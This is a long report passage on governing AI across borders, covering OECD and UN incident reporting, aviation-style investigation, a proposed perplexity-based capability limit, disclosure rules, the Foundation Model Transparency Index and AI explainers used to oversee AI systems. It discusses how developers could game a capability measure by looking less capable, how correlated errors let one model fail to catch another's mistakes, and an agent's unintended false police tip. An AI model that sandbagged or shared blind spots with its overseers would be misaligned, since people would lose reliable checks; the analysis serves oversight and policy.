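Reports from different countries are easier to combine if they describe incidents in the same way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework in February 2025. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as the harm, the people affected, the AI system and its task. The framework distinguishes an *incident*, in which AI contributes to harm, from a *hazard*, in which AI could plausibly lead to harm. For example, a wrong dose suggested by an AI assistant is a hazard if a pharmacist catches it in time.

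The European Commission wants its incident reports to align with the OECD's work. A common form would help the French and British regulators match their cases, provided hospitals knew which model and version they were using. That is the first of the five questions for a dependant, and many hospitals can't answer it.

The OECD also runs an incident monitor, which uses software to collect cases from the news. It can include countries with no reporting law, but it misses incidents that journalists don't report, and 15 bleeds in 15 hospitals would probably not make the news. It can also get details wrong, as it did for the September chatbot outages.

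Developers use a separate OECD questionnaire to report how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. They describe how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. A hospital could use the answers to compare suppliers, but the OECD can't compel companies to respond and doesn't audit their answers.

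### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN has wider membership than the OECD but no more power over AI companies. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Its yearly report summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Military AI is outside the panel's mandate. The panel can't demand data from companies, inspect a model or investigate an incident, so its view of the hospital case would depend on what others had published.

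The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. They discuss safety, human rights, the gap between rich and poor countries, and how to make national rules work together. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion, but the Dialogue can't adopt binding rules.

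International panels can be useful without legal powers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has none, but governments negotiate from its findings. However, climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while AI companies hold much of the evidence about how their models behave. The UN's AI panel would be much more informative if governments gave it anonymised incident reports.

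### China and the countries outside most forums

China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7 and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, and promised to help developing countries build their own AI. The proposal appeals to countries that had no part in writing the OECD's or G7's principles. The organization would also give China more influence over the rules, as Western-led forums do for their members.

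China has some of the world's shortest deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have had four hours. The reports go to Chinese authorities, so a hospital in Zambia that used a Chinese AI model would not necessarily hear about an incident in China involving the same model.

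The United States opposes giving the UN a larger role. A White House official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the scientific panel, the only expert panel on AI that answers to all UN members. Paraguay and the United States, which has the most important AI developers, voted against.

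In 2024 a UN advisory body counted membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. Most of the 118 are in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. They have little say over what the common reporting forms cover. Their hospitals may use the same models as French ones, but with fewer specialists to notice a wrong dose. Their reports could also reveal faults that richer countries miss, because models often perform worse for languages and populations that are scarce in their training data.

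### Air accidents as a model

Civil aviation shows that almost all countries can take part in a shared system for investigating accidents. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires a country to hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident on its territory. Annex 13 to the convention, first adopted in 1951, sets out how to conduct it. The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability, which courts can still do separately.

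The country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation. The airline's home country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each send a representative. The investigators normally send out a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to publish a final one within a year. An authority that receives one of their safety recommendations has 90 days to say what it will do. The rules also restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for anything other than the investigation, so that pilots and engineers have less reason to stay silent.

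The Boeing 737 MAX crashes tested this system. In October 2018 one crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and Indonesian investigators issued a preliminary report within a month. In March 2019 a second crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Data from the two flights looked similar, and within three days regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft, with China among the first and the United States among the last. International cooperation helped regulators recognise a shared fault after only two accidents, though it did not prevent the second.

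AI lacks several of the conditions that made this possible.

| What investigators need | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| An event that people notice | A crash is obvious | Wrong advice can look like an ordinary complication |
| A known version | Each aircraft has a registration and a certified design | A supplier can change a model without its customers knowing |
| Independent evidence | Investigators collect standard flight recorders | Suppliers hold the logs, in formats they choose |
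| An independent investigator | Many countries have a specialised agency | Regulators investigate within their own sectors |
| A reason to cooperate | Airlines need permission to land in other countries | Suppliers can often sell online with no such permission |

The last of these may be the hardest to create. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that maintains the annex, can't fine a country for ignoring it, but a country with poor aviation oversight risks having its airlines banned elsewhere. The EU has similar leverage over AI companies because they want to sell to its customers, while Zambia on its own has very little.

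In one respect, AI failures are easier to investigate than plane crashes, because investigators can't fly a wrecked aircraft again but can rerun a saved AI system. They could run a copy of the dosing assistant on thousands of invented patients to find which ones it endangers, but only if the company has kept the faulty version and the instructions the assistant was given. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require their logs to be kept for at least six months, which would have been long enough to trace the Philadelphia tip.

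AI law would also have to change to separate learning from blame as aviation does. Under the AI Act, a company reports a serious incident to an authority that may later fine it, so its lawyers have reason to keep the report short. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics about their own mistakes. NASA can't punish them, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, generally waives penalties for those who promptly report unintentional violations. An independent body could offer AI companies and hospitals a similar channel for near misses. Reporting of serious injuries should stay compulsory, because a company could otherwise use confidentiality to keep victims from learning what had happened.

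### A shared limit on AI capability

Incident reports are written after harm has occurred, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss a measure that companies could use to decide when to pause before building more capable models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal figures for *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models on it and base shared safety standards partly on the results.

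A language model reads text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a test sentence has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

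Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that the loss on OpenAI's test text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a more recent model. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to *common limits* that they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

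Comparing two companies' figures directly could mislead, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose another model splits each of the four words in the test sentence into two tokens. It gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1/256, but over eight tokens, so its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, or 2. That is half the first model's perplexity, although it predicts the sentence no better. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to any limit. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this difference. Pachocki's proposal allows for such a correction, since it also mentions other measurements.

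Other ways to distort the measure are harder to correct. Companies normally want high test scores, but under a limit they would benefit from looking less capable. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. A company could leave text similar to the test out of its model's early training and teach the same material later. It could also choose a test on which its models do badly. An outside body could prevent companies from choosing a favourable test by testing all their models on the same secret text, but to detect the change in training it would need to know how each company had trained its models.

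Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The loss figures don't include that later stage of training, in which models learn from rewards to write code, solve problems and behave as intended.

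Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much this omission might matter. Open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace, so a year's progress would take nearly two years. The delay could be shorter, because companies facing a limit would probably put more money into the later stages of training.

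A limit that slows progress by even a few months could be worthwhile if researchers used the time well. It would also have to bind companies that prefer not to slow down, or the careful ones would lose business to them. Rivals that agree to hold back products may need permission from competition authorities. The measure is unrelated to whether a model's advice is right for a particular patient, so the dosing assistant could have been well within any limit.

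### One authority or many

Some people want a single international authority for AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most capable systems might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A central body could collect reports from every country, employ experts whom small countries can't afford, and negotiate with companies on behalf of all countries. It would also need only 193 reporting arrangements, one for each country, instead of the 18,528 needed if every pair of countries shared reports directly.

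The nuclear comparison makes the idea look somewhat more workable than it is. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but a thief can copy a model onto a few disks and leave the original in place. Large collections of chips are easier to find, so governments could learn more from inspections about who is training very large models than about who is using them. Oversight could also fail everywhere at once if a single body missed a danger, served its most powerful members or waited for a unanimous vote. The United States opposes central control and China is proposing an organisation in Shanghai, so a treaty giving one body real power over both seems a long way off.

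The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the alternative, *polycentric* governance, in which many independent authorities of different sizes make and enforce rules for overlapping areas. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared small police departments around Indianapolis with the large city force that served similar neighbourhoods. The small departments generally did as well or better at patrolling and responding to calls, but work such as running a crime laboratory benefited from a larger scale. She concluded that neither size was best for everything. In 2010 she applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and countries could start cutting emissions before a global agreement existed.

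When there are many authorities, one hesitating doesn't stop another from acting, as China did over the 737 MAX. Governments can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. But overlapping authorities can leave gaps that each expects another to fill, and companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest. In the communities that Ostrom found managing forests and fisheries well, people could usually see whether their neighbours were following the rules. Regulators can't see inside one another's AI suppliers, so many authorities with no shared information might do worse than her examples suggest.

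The Indianapolis findings suggest dividing the work by scale. Counting similar incidents benefits from a large scale, as the crime laboratory did, because the pattern in the hospital case was much clearer when all 15 patients were considered together. National regulators already have the local knowledge and legal authority needed to investigate a hospital, punish a company or stop the use of a product. Weather services divide their work similarly, with WMO setting the terms for sharing data and each country issuing its own warnings.

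France, Britain and Zambia could begin sharing incident reports without a treaty. Each regulator would keep its powers and send a short record of every serious incident to a common pool, giving the product, model version, date and type of harm. They would need a confidentiality agreement and someone to pay the analysts. This might cost less than having one country investigate a fault that another had already explained. The regulators would still depend on the US company to tell them which model version each hospital had been using. France and Britain could make providing this information a condition of selling there, and could share it with Zambia.

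## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the seven cases, people who depended on a system had to get their answers from a company that might have been at fault. Regulators who have to ask a supplier which model a hospital was using are in this position. The table compares the cases. The reporting rules in its last row are real, but the dosing incident used to illustrate them is hypothetical.

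| Case | Who depends | Boundary the problem crosses | What dependants could answer | What helped | Time to learn what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' outside AI | Banks and their customers | From banks to suppliers, many of them abroad | Partly what they depend on | Registers of suppliers | No single failure to explain |
| Cloud and chatbot outages | Businesses and people using AI services | Between layers of suppliers | What was down; why, for two of three outages | Suppliers' published accounts | Under an hour for Amazon's engineers, over two for Cloudflare's; one cause partly unknown after three months |
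| Flight stoppage | Airlines and passengers | Between an agency, its contractor and equipment makers | Roughly what had failed | Isolating two sites, then an investigation | 18 days for a detailed account, parts of it disputed |
| Data centres leaving the grid | Grid companies and electricity users | From the grid into customers' buildings | Nothing about the settings beforehand | The review by NERC, the reliability body | About six months |
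| AI weather forecasts | Weather services and the public worldwide | National borders | How well it works and what to use instead | Shared data and public scoring | A few days per forecast |
| False police tip | A police department that hadn't chosen to use AI | From an agent's operator to a stranger's website | None of the five questions | The developer's own logs | 81 days |
| Reporting harm across countries | Hospitals and patients | National laws and sectors | Often not even which model they use | Deadlines and common forms, so far little tested | No real incident to time |

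### Quiet failures take longest to explain

Explanations came fastest for failures that stopped people from doing something. Customers and reporters soon questioned Amazon, Cloudflare and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The data centres kept running when they disconnected from the grid, and no detective read the false tip, so hardly anyone outside asked about those failures. A handful of cases can't prove a rule, but if the pattern holds, explanations may come slowly when AI gives slightly wrong advice, because such advice rarely stops people from doing what they were doing.

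AI models caused little of the trouble. The outages with known causes and the flight stoppage came from an address list, a database change and a router installation, and the grid events came from protective switches. Only the false tip came from a model doing something its developer hadn't intended. The cases are therefore good evidence that hidden shared parts fail, but much weaker evidence that a shared model will. Most of the evidence on shared models comes from tests in which different models make the same mistakes.

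Weather forecasting looks much better than the other cases, but weather services had shared checks before they came to depend on AI, so this case doesn't show that a sector can build them afterwards.

### Which tool answers which question

| Question | Most useful tool | What the tool can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| What do I depend on? | Registers of suppliers and subcontractors | Settings and habits that no contract mentions |
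| What is it doing? | Identifiers, permissions and logs | Somebody to read the logs |
| How well does it work? | Shared verification, in which outsiders score results against outcomes | An answer where nobody records outcomes |
| Why did it fail? | Investigations with independent access to records | A duty to fix the cause |
| What can I use instead? | Drills and working fallbacks | Proof that the fallback will survive the same fault |

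These tools are poor substitutes for one another. A register of suppliers wouldn't have warned grid operators about the voltage counters, because it lists companies, not their equipment. Anthropic's logs were good enough to reconstruct the false tip, but nobody read them for 72 days. Registers and drills work best together, because a register can reveal a shared cloud that a drill would miss.

Dependants do worst on the question *What can I use instead?*, because people tend to believe they have a fallback until they need it, as the FAA did with its backup lines. One could argue that they do worse on *How well does it work?*, since only about half of the UK financial firms that completed the full survey monitored their AI continuously. But a bank that has never measured its vendor's error rate can at least tell that it doesn't know it.

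The neglect is odd, because a drill doesn't require the supplier's help. It is probably because a drill interrupts paying work now, while its benefit comes in an outage that may be years away.

### What a simplified picture leaves out

Registers, identifiers and scores all replace a complicated system with a short description. James C. Scott's main criticism of such descriptions is that officials remade the world to fit them. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he describes what the German foresters did after they had learned to count trees. They replaced mixed forests with straight rows of spruce or pine, all the same age, which were easier to measure and cut. For nearly a century yields were steady and costs low. Then growth fell steeply, because clearing the undergrowth and fallen wood had depleted the soil of nutrients, and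 the uniform trees were more vulnerable to disease and storms.

An AI register meant to reveal concentration could similarly help to create it. If a health ministry approved only the two models with the best paperwork, hospitals would be much easier to oversee, but a single faulty update could affect half of them.

Scott also objects that official pictures push out local knowledge. He describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which tells each of them where it goes. Several nearby towns have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher can't use either name safely. The state therefore calls it Route 77.

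The three replies in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* are mostly sympathetic, but those by the economists Donald Boudreaux and J. Bradford DeLong complicate the argument. Boudreaux points out that standard names let far more strangers trade and cooperate, and that early states' ignorance of their subjects had not made those subjects free or rich. DeLong cites the emperor Justinian's complaint in 542 that landlords were hiring away soldiers the state had trained and paid for. One landlord's tenant, though a free man, called himself the landlord's "wretched slave". The emperor's limited knowledge of the countryside had protected the landlord rather than the tenant.

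*A review of seeing like a state in six tweets* makes a blunter objection. Scott blames the disasters he describes on a combination of legibility, an ideology of grand planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. The review compares this to blaming a wildfire on dry brush, drought, wind and a committed arsonist. On this view, Scott should have criticised authoritarian power first.

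These replies carry more weight for AI than for Scott's peasants, because the official records here mostly describe suppliers, and large technology companies can defend themselves. The danger returns when the records describe ordinary people. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which covers more than 1.3 billion people. Aadhaar helped to bring banking to hundreds of millions, but when it failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations and pensions. A local official who knew them could have confirmed who they were, if the rules had allowed it. For the same reason, an incident form for AI should leave room for a nurse to describe something that fits none of the boxes.

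### Measures that people learn to beat

France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. According to Scott, peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century.

An essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a subtler example from the Chicago grain trade. Buyers needed a few broad grades to trade grain without inspecting it. Owners of grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the poorer grain at the lower price got none of the extra profit.

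Suppliers can game averages in the same way with AI. A rule might allow a diagnostic system to be wrong in at most 5% of cases. A system that gets 2% of 900 easy cases and 30% of 100 hard ones wrong makes 18 + 30 = 48 mistakes in 1,000 cases, or 4.8%. It passes, although it fails nearly a third of the patients who most need it. A supplier whose system failed the test could pass by adding easy cases, without improving on the hard ones.

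Regulators can make this harder by requiring separate results for hard cases and by checking a random sample themselves. Most of the problem doesn't arise in weather forecasting, because nobody can change the weather to improve a score.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

Governments have made companies publish facts for over a century, and researchers have studied when this works. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) examines rules that require specific facts in a standard format for a specific purpose, such as calorie counts on menus. Such a rule works through what the paper calls an "action cycle". People have to notice the information, understand it and use it when they choose. The company then has to notice that choices have changed and respond by reducing the risk.

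The Ash Center's *Full Disclosure* (2009) summarises a book in which the same researchers analysed 18 policies and found that disclosure was often ineffective or even counterproductive. Hospitals that had to report some aspects of patient safety, for example, had reason to neglect the others or to turn away high-risk patients. Useless warnings also do harm, because people who learn to ignore official alerts may ignore a real one, as a policy brief from Harvard's Taubman Center observes.

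The cycle can weaken quickly. If suppliers had to publish their AI's error rates to 1,000 hospitals, perhaps 600 would see the figures, 300 would understand them, and 60 of those could switch supplier. Only 6% of the hospitals could then punish a bad supplier. If all 600 understood the figures and one in five could still switch, that 60 would rise to 120. If everyone who understood them could switch, it would rise to 300. Here, a ministry would do more good by making suppliers easier to replace than by making the figures easier to understand.

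Weyl and colleagues report a real and more extreme case. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company disabled both models for every customer within hours. Even a clear explanation was of little use to a customer with no other model ready.

There are two good replies to this pessimism. First, a company may not know which customers are about to leave, so even 60 attentive hospitals could make it more careful with all 1,000. Second, managers sometimes act before anyone reads the figures. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public or press had responded. An AI supplier that had to count its errors might likewise find some it wanted to fix before publication.

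Weil and colleagues would choose a tool other than disclosure when no agreed measure exists, when officials can't explain the risk clearly, or when varied responses to the information would leave people exposed to an unacceptable danger. Governments ban mercury in food instead of labelling it. By that reasoning, a binding rule that data centres stay connected during brief faults is better than a public list of their settings, because few people could use the list and an attacker might exploit it.

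### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what AI developers disclose is an annual index led by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. It covers companies that make *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies by how many of 100 yes-or-no indicators they satisfy. Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it.

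Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall partly reflects changes to the index, since only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, which averaged 21.5. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

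Other evidence suggests that openness did decline. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing, energy and emissions behind its training, although it remained one of the highest scorers.

The findings on testing are the most worrying for a business that depends on a model. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test material overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well and still do badly on a customer's work.

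The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. This fits the action cycle, because business customers can ask awkward questions and switch suppliers. The group is small, though, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39.

The index is also relevant to the argument that disclosure helps attackers. Eight companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think disclosing this much detail does little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. But a general description of safeguards is much less useful to an attacker than a list of data centres' protective settings.

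A hospital would still have a lot to find out about a model with a perfect score, because the index measures what developers publish, not how well their models behave. It also doesn't cover the scheduling or dosing software that another company has built on top of the model.

### AI that explains AI-run systems

Few people have time to read all this material, but AI could read it for them, and the index includes a trial of this. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. It did best with facts scattered across many pages and worst with long technical documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. The agent ran on Anthropic's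 Claude 4, and Anthropic was one of the six companies, so the model was gathering evidence about its own maker. The researchers checked everything by hand, which a busy hospital would not do.

An AI explainer can only work from what somebody has recorded. Before July 2024, no summary of the grid operators' files could have revealed voltage counters that the operators had never heard of. People can also write the records with the explainer in mind. According to the Knight essay, if senior officials judge their juniors by AI-written reports, the juniors will fill the files with documents that make them look good. The essay also says that models trained to do well on average do worse in rare situations and may give no sign of it. People would need an explainer most during a new kind of failure, and it might be unreliable then even if it is excellent on ordinary days.

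A shared fault is harder to deal with, because the explainer then confirms the system's mistake. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how many of the more accurate model's mistakes a second model exposes by disagreeing:

share exposed = 1 − (rate at which both make the mistake / more accurate model's error rate)

Suppose a system accepts 5% of false claims and an explainer accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, and the explainer exposes 90% of the system's mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, the average for models from the same family in one set of tests, both accept the same false claim about 2.9% of the time, and the explainer exposes only 43% of the system's mistakes. If the explainer shares all the system's mistakes, it exposes none. The explainer's error rate is 10% in all three cases, so testing it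 alone would not reveal the difference.

Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds, as Kim and colleagues do, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also finds that harder questions explain little of the trend. Choosing a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models for judging work against set criteria, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. Some of those may not be errors, since the human raters disagreed with each other or followed unwritten conventions.

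Gorbett and colleagues also trained software to detect errors that two models share. Given one false claim and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hospital staff could test an explainer by planting known faults, such as 50 false entries, in a copy of the system's records. If it reports only 20, they know that entries it doesn't flag may still be wrong. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the test probably overstates how well the explainer finds them. The explainer should also link each statement to the original record, and staff should regularly check a sample of these statements against evidence that no AI produced, such as a count of patients.

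Weyl and colleagues cite economists who argue that as text and code become almost free to produce, people's capacity to check them becomes the scarce resource. AI explainers can greatly extend that capacity by telling people where to look, but they save less of it than they seem to, because somebody has to check the explainers too.

### Testing the disempowerment scenario

The seven cases support part of the argument that people could stop understanding an economy run by AI. Grid operators didn't know how their largest customers would behave, although no AI had hidden it from them. Data centres counted each switch to backup power as a success, which is a mild version of the misleading measures in Christiano's story. The larger grid event of July 2026 shows that people can understand a danger and still be slow to remove it.

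Other parts of the table count against the scenario, at least for now. Engineers traced most of these failures to causes that people could understand. Amazon's staff repaired the address list by hand, and grid operators restored the balance in nine minutes. Weather services adopted AI quickly and still know how accurate their forecasts are, partly because they kept their older models. Depending on AI has therefore not meant losing understanding where people kept an independent way to check.

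The cases can't test the argument's larger economic and political premises. None of them shows what happens to wages when AI does most of the work, or whether a government treats people worse once it no longer needs them. They also don't show whether people could recover influence after losing it, because people were still in charge in every case.

The cases are also a biased sample, because the table includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The false tip would be missing if Anthropic had not reviewed its old test records.
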